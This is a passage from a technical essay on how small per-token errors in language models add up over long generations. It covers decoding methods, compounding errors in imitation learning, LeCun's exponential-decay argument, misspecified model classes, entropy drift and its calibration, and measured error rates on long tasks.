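All of these guarantees assume that prompts come from the training distribution. D is an average over source texts, so a small D guarantees little about how the model continues prompts that are rare in those texts.

These guarantees also assume plain sampling at temperature 1. A bound on the distance between P and Q doesn't cover sampling at lower temperatures, greedy decoding (which always picks the most likely next token), or truncated sampling (which removes unlikely tokens before sampling).

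In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) study which goals different decoding methods achieve when the next-token probabilities are exactly right. The two goals are producing new samples from the source and producing the single output most likely to be correct. Plain sampling achieves the first for every source. Deterministic methods such as greedy decoding fail at it whenever the source has any randomness. Their log loss as imitators is then infinite, because they give probability zero to texts that the source produces.

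Randomness is a handicap for the second goal. If 60% of source texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% name Sydney, a perfect imitator that samples is wrong 40% of the time, while greedy decoding is always right. If the percentages were swapped, greedy decoding would always be wrong.

Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most likely sequence either. Suppose 60% of orders are for tea and 40% are for coffee, and 52% of the tea orders and 90% of the coffee orders are hot. Greedy decoding picks tea and then hot, which has a probability of 0.31, although hot coffee has a probability of 0.36. Looking two tokens ahead would solve this case, but Trauger and Tewari show that looking further ahead can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. They prove that any method that finds the best output for every source by querying only next-token probabilities has a running time that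 grows exponentially with length.

They find that a temperature other than 1 reproduces the source only if the source is uniform or deterministic. With the original drink orders and a perfect model, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16. Ten independent orders are then all for tea 19% of the time, compared with 2.8% in the source. A developer can measure this damage by scoring held-out text with the sharpened probabilities. The resulting loss has its own D, and the bounds apply to that D. Changing the temperature for every token is the same operation as scaling the model's final layer. Once training has reached the point that Zucchet and Linderman describe, where this scaling no longer lowers the loss, such a change can only raise D on the training data.

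Trauger and Tewari leave truncated methods to future work, but removing any token that the source sometimes uses makes D infinite. The actual gap between the source and the output can also be large. If the model is perfect and a method removes the least likely 5% of probability at every step, 99.4% of 100-token source texts contain at least one token that the method would have removed, while no text generated with the method does. With an imperfect model, truncation may help, since it can remove openings like "cocoa" that the source never uses. Whether it brings the output closer to the source overall depends on how much of the removed probability was the model's error, which D does not measure.

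## How small errors add up over long sequences

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token means that the model's probability for the actual next token is only about 1% lower, on geometric average, than the source's. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds up to a D of 10 nats, where neither of the earlier inequalities is useful in practice. Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of 0.1 after 2 tokens and 0.5 after 50, and it guarantees nothing from 200 tokens on.

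To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, we need D to be at most 0.02. That is 0.00002 nats per token for a 1,000-token text and 0.000002 for a 10,000-token text. For comparison, METR's trend line for OpenAI's base models since early 2026 falls by about 0.00002 nats per hour.

The true gap sometimes grows like this. Suppose the source tosses a fair coin and the model's coin lands heads 57% of the time. The model's excess loss is 0.0099 nats per toss, and the difference is hard to detect in ten tosses. Over 1,000 tosses, the source averages 500 heads and the model 570, with a standard deviation of about 16. The probability of at least 536 heads is about 1% under the source and 99% under the model.

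An equally large D can be harmless. If every source text ends with a copyright sign, and the model matches the source exactly except that it gives this sign a probability of 1 in 22,000, then D is again 10 nats and the total variation distance is again close to 1. However, the texts differ in only one character.

### A model that writes junk 99% of the time

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a more worrying example, credited to van den Oord and Dambre. The paper is about images, but the argument applies unchanged to text. If a model draws from the source 1% of the time and writes junk, such as random tokens, the other 99%, it still gives every source text at least 1% of the probability that the source gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats above the entropy, however long the texts are. Over 1,000 tokens,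 that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, less than half the excess in the coin example.

By the coin bound, anything true of all source texts must be true of at least a fraction e^(−D) of rollouts, which is 1% when D = ln 100. The mixture only just meets this minimum, since exactly 1% of its rollouts are free of junk. The guarantee is weak at this D because models this bad exist, so a better proof could not strengthen it.

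The 4.61 nats would be hard to notice in a comparison of models. Theis and colleagues note that models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4 was at least 150 nats per 1,000 tokens from the source.

The mixture also predicts real text almost as well as the source does. Its next-token prediction is an average of the source's prediction and the junk's, weighted by the probability that the text so far came from each. At the start, the odds in favour of the source are 1 to 99. Each token multiplies those odds by the source's probability for that token divided by the junk's. Suppose the source gives a typical token a probability of 5% and the junk is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The ratio is then 2,500, so the odds in favour of the source are about 25 to 1 after one real token and more than 60,000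 to 1 after two. From the third token on, the mixture's predictions are nearly identical to the source's, so nearly all of the 4.61 nats of extra loss come from the first token.

A user who always supplies a real prompt of a few words would therefore never see the junk. Theis and colleagues similarly note that a model that generates terrible samples can still work very well for filling in missing pixels and classifying images. They also give the reverse example, a mixture in which a bad model has 1% of the weight and a store of memorised training images has the other 99%. Nearly all the mixture's samples look real, while its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats worse than the bad model's. So you can't judge a model's log loss by looking at its samples either.

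Prompting with real text doesn't always help, though. Consider a model that predicts like the source except that, at every token, it has a 0.5% chance of switching permanently to junk that the source never writes. Its excess loss is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats per token. The chance that it generates 1,000 tokens without switching is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.7%. A real prompt doesn't change this, because the model can switch at any later token.

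### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In that example, the model goes wrong because it continues from its own bad output. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learned to steer a car in a video game from screenshots paired with a person's steering. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors. The car still left the road three or four times per lap, and more training data didn't fix it. Once a small error moved the car off center, the images no longer looked like those in the training data, so the next steering decision was worse.

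Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on an imitator's mistakes that grows with the square of the run's length. Suppose the imitator picks the wrong action at a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's own runs. In its own run of H steps, it would make Hε mistakes if they had no effect on later steps. Because mistakes can lead to more mistakes, it can make up to H²ε.

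*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example that reaches the bound, in which the imitator's total loss is (1 − εH) × J + H²ε, where J is the demonstrator's total loss. Driving on a road that starts beside a cliff would be such a case. Since ε is an average over the steps, an imitator can make all its mistakes at the first step, where it is then wrong with probability εH. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, it drives over the cliff in 10% of runs and loses all 1,000 steps each time, an average loss of 100 steps per run. With H = 2,000 and the same ε, it drives over the cliff in 20% of runs and loses all 2,000 steps, an average loss of 400 steps per run.

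The growth is much the same when the mistakes are spread evenly. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate the effect for an imitator that never recovers from an error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. For ε = 0.0001, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 48 at H = 1,000 and 187 at H = 2,000.

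One factor of H comes from the growing chance of at least one mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. The second factor disappears if we give the whole run a single score from 0 to 1. Quadratic growth therefore doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees about error rates and pass rates, which are probabilities for complete texts.

In generated text, one early mistake can cause many later ones. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor with error rate ε makes an expected H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes over H steps when it runs on its own output. The formula applies to a source that repeats a single bit and a model that copies the previous bit but flips it with probability ε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the model makes one mistake on average when given the true previous bit and 284 when given its own previous output,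 even though D, the KL divergence between source and model over the whole sequence, is only 1.0 nat.

These examples assume an error rate without showing that a learner would end up with it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, an imitator that copies what it has seen makes no mistakes after a single demonstration. But they prove that in other environments no learner can avoid quadratic growth. With S possible states and n demonstrations, any learner loses about S × H²/n steps in the worst case, even if it can consult the demonstrator during training. A state that comes up in fewer than one run in n is probably missing from the data, so the imitator has to guess there, and a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the run.

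The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can correct it. Ross and colleagues show that if the imitator makes errors at rate ε on its own runs, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the extra penalty over H steps is at most uHε. On an open road u is small, because a good driver can return to the lane within seconds. To get a low error rate on the imitator's own runs, they let it drive while a person records the correct steering for each image, then retrain it with these records added to the data. In Bagnell's account, the car soon almost never left the road, with no more examples than before. Pretraining on a fixed corpus does not collect corrections to the model's own output in this way.

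### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks compounding errors are fatal to language models. On a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) lets e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun calls such models "doomed" on the slide and writes that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He made the same claim at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

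The model with a 0.5% chance of derailing at each token follows LeCun's formula exactly. If every source text is correct, at least a fraction e^(−D) of the rollouts are correct, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the excess loss per token is constant, this lower bound also shrinks exponentially with length. So the formula describes the worst case possible at a given log loss, but trained models aren't necessarily close to it.

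The argument for exponential decay does not depend on errors being independent, although critics usually attack that assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the set of correct answers, given that the text was still correct before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct answer is the product of all the factors (1 − eₜ), however the errors depend on one another. This product decays exponentially if eₜ stays above some fixed positive level as the text gets longer, so the main question is whether eₜ falls with length.

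*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that tokens divide into a few key tokens, which affect long-range coherence, and a large remainder that are almost always right. If k of a text's n tokens are key, and the error rates are e_key for key tokens and e_non for the rest, the chance that the whole text is correct is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has 10 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have a rate of 0.001%, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time.

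LeCun's formula also gives 90% with this example's average error rate of 0.011%, so the uneven error rates don't improve the result by themselves. The chance that a longer text is correct depends on how the number of key tokens grows. If it grows in proportion to the length, a text of 100,000 tokens has a 0.002% chance of being correct, as LeCun's formula predicts. If it grows with the square root of the length, the chance is 13%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length, and that the error rate on ordinary tokens falls towards zero as context accumulates. Both assumptions are plausible, but the paper's whole argument depends on them.

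Other replies point out that models can recover from errors. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. The formula still holds if a text that makes a mistake and repairs it counts as correct, but e is then much smaller than the rate at which the model writes something false. A model that completes a 10,000-token task half the time has an average e of about 0.007%, even if it makes and fixes dozens of slips. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, similarly accepts the algebra and asks whether independent, unrecoverable errors are a good model of systems that check their work with a verifier.

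Early errors can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which errors left in the context raise the failure rate at step t to about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate after a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the failure rate at step 200 is about 0.7%. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. Because the effect starts only after the first error, it can make a flawed text worse but doesn't change the chance of a flawless one, which is still (1 − q)ⁿ for n steps.

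Next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over sequences, but this does not show that small errors stay small. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that it concerns only what such a model could express, whereas the worry is about a realistic model that makes small errors at each step. Only measurements on long generations can settle how fast eₜ changes in practice.

### Why longer texts need not be harder to learn

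The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In practice, a developer has a number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that, with log loss, this extra training data can offset the accumulation of errors over longer sequences.

Their theorem uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Its square is

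h² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

summed over all complete sequences y. It is zero when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no sequence in common. The total variation distance always lies between h²/2 and h. For the drink orders h² is 0.084, so the total variation distance has to be between 0.042 and 0.29, and it is 0.17. Unlike KL divergence, h² stays finite when the model gives probability zero to something in the source, which can easily happen after training on a limited sample.

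Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem for language models. Suppose training picks the model with the lowest log loss on n independent texts, out of a class of M models that includes the source itself. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n.

The horizon doesn't appear in the theorem because the proof counts each text as one draw, however many tokens it has. A wrong model Q can be selected only if it gives the n texts at least as much probability as the source P does. For a single text, the average of √(Q/P) under the source is Σ√(PQ), which equals 1 − h²/2. For n independent texts, the average of the product is (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average, so this also bounds the chance that Q is selected.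 Adding up the chances for at most M wrong models gives a bound of M × e^(−nh²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the theorem.

For a network with a million parameters of 16 bits each, ln M is at most 11.1 million. To guarantee a Hellinger distance of 0.1, and therefore a total variation distance of at most 0.1, the theorem requires about 2.2 billion texts of any length. For a billion parameters, the requirement is 2.2 trillion texts, which is probably more documents than any corpus holds. Counting parameter settings is crude because many of them give nearly the same model. Still, the theorem is more useful for explaining why errors need not grow with text length than for certifying any large model.

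The bound doesn't depend on the horizon H partly because the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. With a separate network for each position, ln M would be H times as large, and the bound would depend on H again. The same dependence appears in Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, where the demonstrator can follow a different rule at every step, so seeing a state at step 5 provides no information about what to do in it at step 6. This gives one factor of H, and the other comes from adding up the error over H steps.

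Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on standard reinforcement-learning tasks and on language generation. They varied the horizon for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider, scoring total reward on a fixed scale. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

### When no model in the class is right

The theorem requires that the class contain the source. In realistic cases it doesn't, and researchers call such a class misspecified. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors differ from a human driver's eyes, so it can't match the driver exactly, whatever it learns. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of a network with limited capacity that has to represent all the text on the internet, and a small model that imitates a large one.

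Under misspecification, when no model in the class matches the source exactly, the most one can ask for is a model nearly as close to the source as the best in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that minimising log loss can miss this target by a factor that grows with the horizon H, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In their examples, the best model has a squared Hellinger distance from the source of at most ε², while the model that minimises log loss has a squared distance of about ε²H, capped at a constant.

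An artificial source shows how this can happen. Suppose 99% of texts are tosses of a fair coin and 1% are all heads. The class contains only coins with a constant bias. The fair coin is an excellent model, wrong only about the 1%. But log loss selects the coin that matches the overall frequency of heads, which is 50.5%. At 1,000 tosses, leaning this far towards heads saves about 10 nats on every all-heads text and costs 0.05 nats on each of the others, so it pays off even though all-heads texts are rare. In long texts the slight lean becomes conspicuous:

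| Tosses per text | Total variation distance, fair coin | Total variation distance, coin with the lowest log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

Rohatgi and colleagues also give an upper bound on this factor. If the source never gives a token more than W times the probability that a model in the class gives it, the factor is at most about H × ln W. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, this bound is multiplied by 1/δ. They remove the 1/δ by training models on several separate parts of the data and comparing them on the rest.

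They also prove that a different learning method can avoid the factor of H. It compares candidate models in pairs on whole texts and replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with a score between −1 and 1. An all-heads text of 1,000 tosses gives the fair coin a log loss of 693 nats, but no text can count for more than 1 under the bounded score, so the outcome depends mainly on the 99% of texts that are ordinary. The method is impractical for large networks because it has to search over pairs of models for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival.

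Changing the per-token loss doesn't solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in some cases, any method that adds up losses token by token must multiply the best model's error by a factor proportional to H, although in the cases they construct that error is only 2^(−H), so the factor hardly matters. They also show that for simple models that score each token with a weighted sum of fixed features, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to one that grows much more slowly than any power of H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to H/K for any constant K, but its running time increases with K.

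### Whether the factor of H is real

Xu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measure all errors in KL divergence and find that sequence length does not amplify the error of the best model in the class. They separate this approximation error from the estimation error, which comes from having only n training texts. In the table, M is the number of candidate models, counted per position when each position has its own parameters.

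| Measure | Factor on the best model's error | Estimation error, separate parameters | Estimation error, shared parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | constant | at most about H ln(HM)/n | about H ln(M)/n |
| Squared Hellinger distance | proportional to H | about H ln(M)/n | about ln(M)/n |

The constant in the first row follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. Under this rule, a model that minimises the sum of the per-token terms also minimises the total. For squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the per-token terms can be up to H times the total, so a method that works token by token can do worse by that factor.

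With KL divergence, the horizon H appears in the estimation error instead, even with shared parameters. Something that happens in one text out of n may be missing from a training set of n texts, and if it later comes up, the model can lose a fixed number of nats on every following token. The expected loss is therefore proportional to H/n. Such rare failures barely affect the Hellinger distance, and coverage can stay good while the KL divergence grows. Xu and colleagues prefer the horizon to appear in the estimation error rather than the approximation error, because only the estimation error shrinks with more data.

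They call the factor of H in Rohatgi and colleagues' result an artefact of the metric. This is correct for the ratio between two errors, and the coin example is consistent with both papers. At 1,000 tosses, D is 6.88 nats for the fair coin and 6.83 for the 50.5% coin, so minimizing log loss selects the better coin as measured by KL divergence. But the smallest D in the class also grows with length, reaching 688 nats at 100,000 tosses, so being within a constant factor of it does not guarantee a small error. As length grows, the 50.5% coin's rollouts become easy to tell from the source, while the fair coin's stay within 0.01 of it in total variation.

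Xu and colleagues' result is most useful when the class contains a model with a small D for whole sequences. If the best D is 0.01 nats, log-loss training with enough data finds a model with a D only slightly higher, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability that model gives any event is within about 0.07 of its true value. If the best achievable excess is a fixed amount per token, as seems likely for a network of fixed size trained on real text, the theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee about long rollouts.

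### Actions on a continuous scale

Everything so far assumes that an imitator chooses from a list, such as tokens or moves in a game. A robot chooses numbers, such as angles and forces, and for these even log loss guarantees little. If a demonstrator always turns a wheel by exactly 10 degrees and the imitator turns it by 10.001, the two never take the same action. The total variation distance between them is 1 and D is infinite, even though the difference may not matter. One has to measure how far apart the actions are and how that distance changes over time.

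Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon. An error that increases by 10% per step, for example, grows from one millionth to 1 in 145 steps. The theorem holds even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it. It applies to every learning method that uses only demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic imitator, or one with random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

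The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps that system steady but would destabilise the other. The imitator can't tell from the data which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any smooth imitator that does match them destabilises one of the systems, where small errors then compound.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. An imitator trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a more flexible distribution, did better, and it improved further when it committed to blocks of four or eight actions. Taking random actions or no action at all produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and in the end both did better than every trained imitator. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations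 are sufficiently spread out, so that the data include the states that small errors lead to. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. The theorem also doesn't apply to text. A small error by a robot changes the position from which it takes its next action. But when a language model's probabilities are slightly off, it still usually draws a token that the source could have drawn, so the prefix contains no sign of the error.

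## What happens in long generations

If a model's rollouts had the same distribution as the source, the model would be as uncertain at token 1,000 of its own text as at token 1,000 of human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy on its own rollouts equals its log loss on human text. Both quantities are averages of −ln Q, the first over text from the model and the second over text from the source. A gap between them proves that Q differs from P, even though nobody knows the entropy of the source. Equality doesn't prove that Q is close to P, since the uniform model of the repeated digits is entropy calibrated but far from its source.

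The equality that Zucchet and Linderman proved looks similar, but it concerns prefixes from real text, where models do well at any length. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares models' log loss on human text with the entropy of their predictions, for contexts from 16 tokens to 100 kilobytes. The loss is only 0 to 4% higher than the entropy throughout that range. The loss on human text also often keeps falling as context grows, up to at least 10,000 characters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

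Braverman and colleagues found in 2019 that language models tend to become less certain the longer they generate text. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text but rose to 61.2 in its own long generations, an increase of 0.95 nats per token. Perplexity also rose for three other models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

### How much drift a low loss allows

Let ε be the excess loss per token. Braverman and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between entropy and log loss at step t, which Cao and colleagues summarise, without constant factors, as ε + √(εt). The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. A prefix of t tokens has an excess loss of about εt, so the probability of any event in the prefix can be off by up to √(εt/2). Where the prefixes differ, the entropy of the next token can differ by up to ln M for a vocabulary of M tokens, which is 10.8 nats when M = 50,000.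 With ε = 0.00002 and t = 1,000, the bound allows a drift of about 0.1 × 10.8 = 1.1 nats, more than GPT-2's, although D is only 0.02 nats.

When D is around 1 nat, the bound allows any amount of drift, and large drifts are possible. For example, if the model that can switch permanently to junk has a 1/T chance of switching at each token, and the junk is random words, its D over T tokens is at most about 1 nat. Yet on average, 37% of the tokens it writes are random.

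Braverman and colleagues also showed how to remove the drift in principle. They raise the model's probability for each whole sequence to a power and rescale:

Q_α(y) = Q(y)^(1+α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They then choose the α that minimises log loss on real text. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to α is zero, which happens exactly when ln Q has the same average under P as under Q_α. The log loss and the entropy of Q_α are both −(1 + α) times that average plus ln Z, so they are equal. The loss also can't go up, since α = 0 gives back the original model.

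This correction differs from lowering the temperature token by token. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. After A the text can continue in only one way, and after B in 1,000 equally likely ways. Squaring the next-token probabilities and rescaling leaves B with 1.2%. Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences and rescaling leaves it with about 0.001%, because each of the 1,000 sequences that start with B has a probability of only 0.0001. The correction therefore mainly suppresses tokens that can be followed by many different, individually unlikely continuations. Computing Z requires a sum over every possible sequence, so Braverman and colleagues tried an approximation that needs less computation because it looks only one token ahead. It lowered the perplexity of an older network's long generations by almost 20 points.

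### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues tested whether scale solves the problem. They used 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Starting from 128 tokens of human text, the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a writing forum and solutions to programming problems. Each model generated up to 1,024 tokens for each of 5,000 examples per dataset. The log loss on human text was flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated text rose.

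They then fitted a power law in model size to the calibration error, meaning the average entropy per generated token minus the average log loss. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. The error fell somewhat faster with size in the newer model families than in the older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. The largest Qwen2.5 model is 144 times the size of the smallest, an increase that cuts the error roughly in half at −0.13 and by more than 80% at −0.35.

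With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes 10¹⁰ times as much data. A developer starting with a trillion tokens would need 10²². With −0.3 it takes about 2,000 times as much. (The measured exponents are for model size, so this assumes that data and model size grow in proportion.)

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) report in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that longer outputs from base models tend to have lower entropy per token. This looks like the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found, but Cheng, Tian and Xu compare whole outputs of different lengths, while Cao and colleagues follow the entropy from one position to the next. Both results can be true, for example if the longest outputs are often stuck in a loop.

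### Why rare tokens matter

Cao and colleagues suggest that the drift comes from rare tokens. Human text contains many of them, so a model has to give them some probability. When the model generates one, its training data contains few examples of what comes next, so the text starts to drift.

Suppose a model has counted a million tokens of text, and 30,000 of them are singletons, tokens that occurred exactly once. If it generates tokens at their observed frequencies, it will produce a singleton 3% of the time. By the Good–Turing estimate (Good, 1953), there is also about a 3% chance that the next token from the source is one that never appeared in the data. Rare tokens as a group make up a real share of the source's text, so log loss penalises a model that neglects them.

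In the simplified model of Cao and colleagues, any singleton in the context permanently derails the text and raises the entropy of later tokens by a fixed amount, C nats. If each token has probability q of derailing the text, the average entropy at step t rises by about qtC, as long as qt is small. With q = 0.0001 and C = 5, the increase at step 1,000 is about 0.5 nats.

How q shrinks with more data depends on the tail of the source. In a power law with exponent α, the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. For α above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, the expected share of singletons among m training tokens is roughly proportional to m^(1/α − 1). The table gives values from the full formula for two exponents.

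| Training tokens, m | Singletons, α = 1.1 | Singletons, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 32% | 0.94% |
| 1 billion | 17% | 0.094% |
| 1 trillion | 9% | 0.0094% |
| Exponent, 1/α − 1 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| Extra data for a tenfold reduction | 10¹¹ times | 1,000 times |

With α = 1.1, new rare tokens keep turning up almost as fast as the old ones become familiar. The percentages aren't realistic for language models, since a model that derailed on 9% of its tokens would rarely finish a sentence. Only the exponents are meant to apply to language models, assuming that ideas and situations in text have a similarly heavy tail.

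The measured word frequencies fit this account fairly well. The power-law exponent was 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for code, which predicts scaling exponents of −0.10 and −0.33. For Wikipedia it was 0.918, which would predict that the error grows slightly with scale, but the derivation doesn't hold for exponents below 1. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are very few for establishing a relationship. A matching exponent also doesn't show that rare tokens set off the drift. A more direct test would be to insert rare tokens into otherwise normal text and measure how the entropy changes afterwards.

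### Why deployed models still write coherent text

People who use assistants rarely see text turn into gibberish, because developers don't deploy base models at temperature 1. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, which reduced entropy but raised log loss. The calibration error reached zero at a similar temperature for models of different sizes. Truncated sampling makes the same tradeoff, since it prevents many generations from becoming incoherent but also rules out some text that humans write.

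Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the largest models, entropy ended up below log loss. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were an exception. They had a larger calibration error than their base models, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a fault in the tokenizer settings. Cheng and colleagues also find that fine-tuning generally reduces entropy, though the amount varies a lot by task. In their models, fine-tuning also removes the tendency of longer outputs to be more predictable per token, and longer outputs often have higher entropy instead.

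Entropy can also be too low. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from one model's Wikipedia continuations by entropy. The lowest-entropy excerpts were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as a long list of tropical storms and an episode summary of *The Office*. The highest-entropy excerpts were incoherent, and those in the middle read well. A model that produced loops half the time and gibberish the other half could have a perfectly calibrated average entropy, so evaluators need to read samples as well as check the average.

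### Whether the trade-off is avoidable

Cao and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, an efficient procedure can remove the calibration error without raising log loss. They approximate the whole-sequence correction one token at a time. The new probability of a token is proportional to

Q(token | prefix)^(1+α) × e^(−αF),

where F is the future entropy, the total uncertainty of everything the adjusted model would write after that token. In the example with tokens A and B, F is zero after A and ln 1,000 after B. With α = 1, the formula leaves B with 0.001%, the same as squaring whole sequences.

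Computing F takes a lot of computation, so the procedure trains predictors of it. It starts at the last position and works backwards, choosing the α for each position that minimises log loss there. The analysis assumes that some efficient learning algorithm can predict F for new prefixes from the source, whichever token comes next, with an average error of at most δ. Under this assumption, the adjusted model's entropy is within about 2δ nats per token of its log loss, provided the α values are close to optimal, and its log loss is no higher than the original model's.

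The assumption is plausible, since F is a single number and neural networks are good at this kind of prediction, but nobody has shown how small δ can be for a large model. The procedure also needs far too much computation to run. It uses a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) describes EPIC, a more practical method that looks only a limited number of tokens ahead. EPIC estimates the entropy of the continuations by sampling, and only for the few candidate tokens that could still be chosen in the random draw. In tests on creative writing and summarisation, a language model acting as judge preferred EPIC's output to that of the usual truncation methods. EPIC also did better on school mathematics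 problems. These results suggest that text can stay coherent while keeping some of the diversity that truncation removes.

### Errors in long tasks

Entropy measures mistakes only indirectly. LeCun's argument depends on how the chance of a first mistake changes as a text gets longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

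Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. So for large models on this task, the chance of a first mistake hardly rose over 100 turns. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell at every model size, and more errors made it fall further. This effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning, makes recovery after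 a mistake less likely.

Self-conditioning is reasonable for a model that only predicts text. A page full of wrong sums probably has a careless author, so the next sum is more likely to be wrong too. We should therefore not expect a lower log loss to remove self-conditioning.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations but didn't test them separately. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of mistakes, or the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes in the checking.

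Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within a single turn. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models tested, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per number. The next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add up 432.

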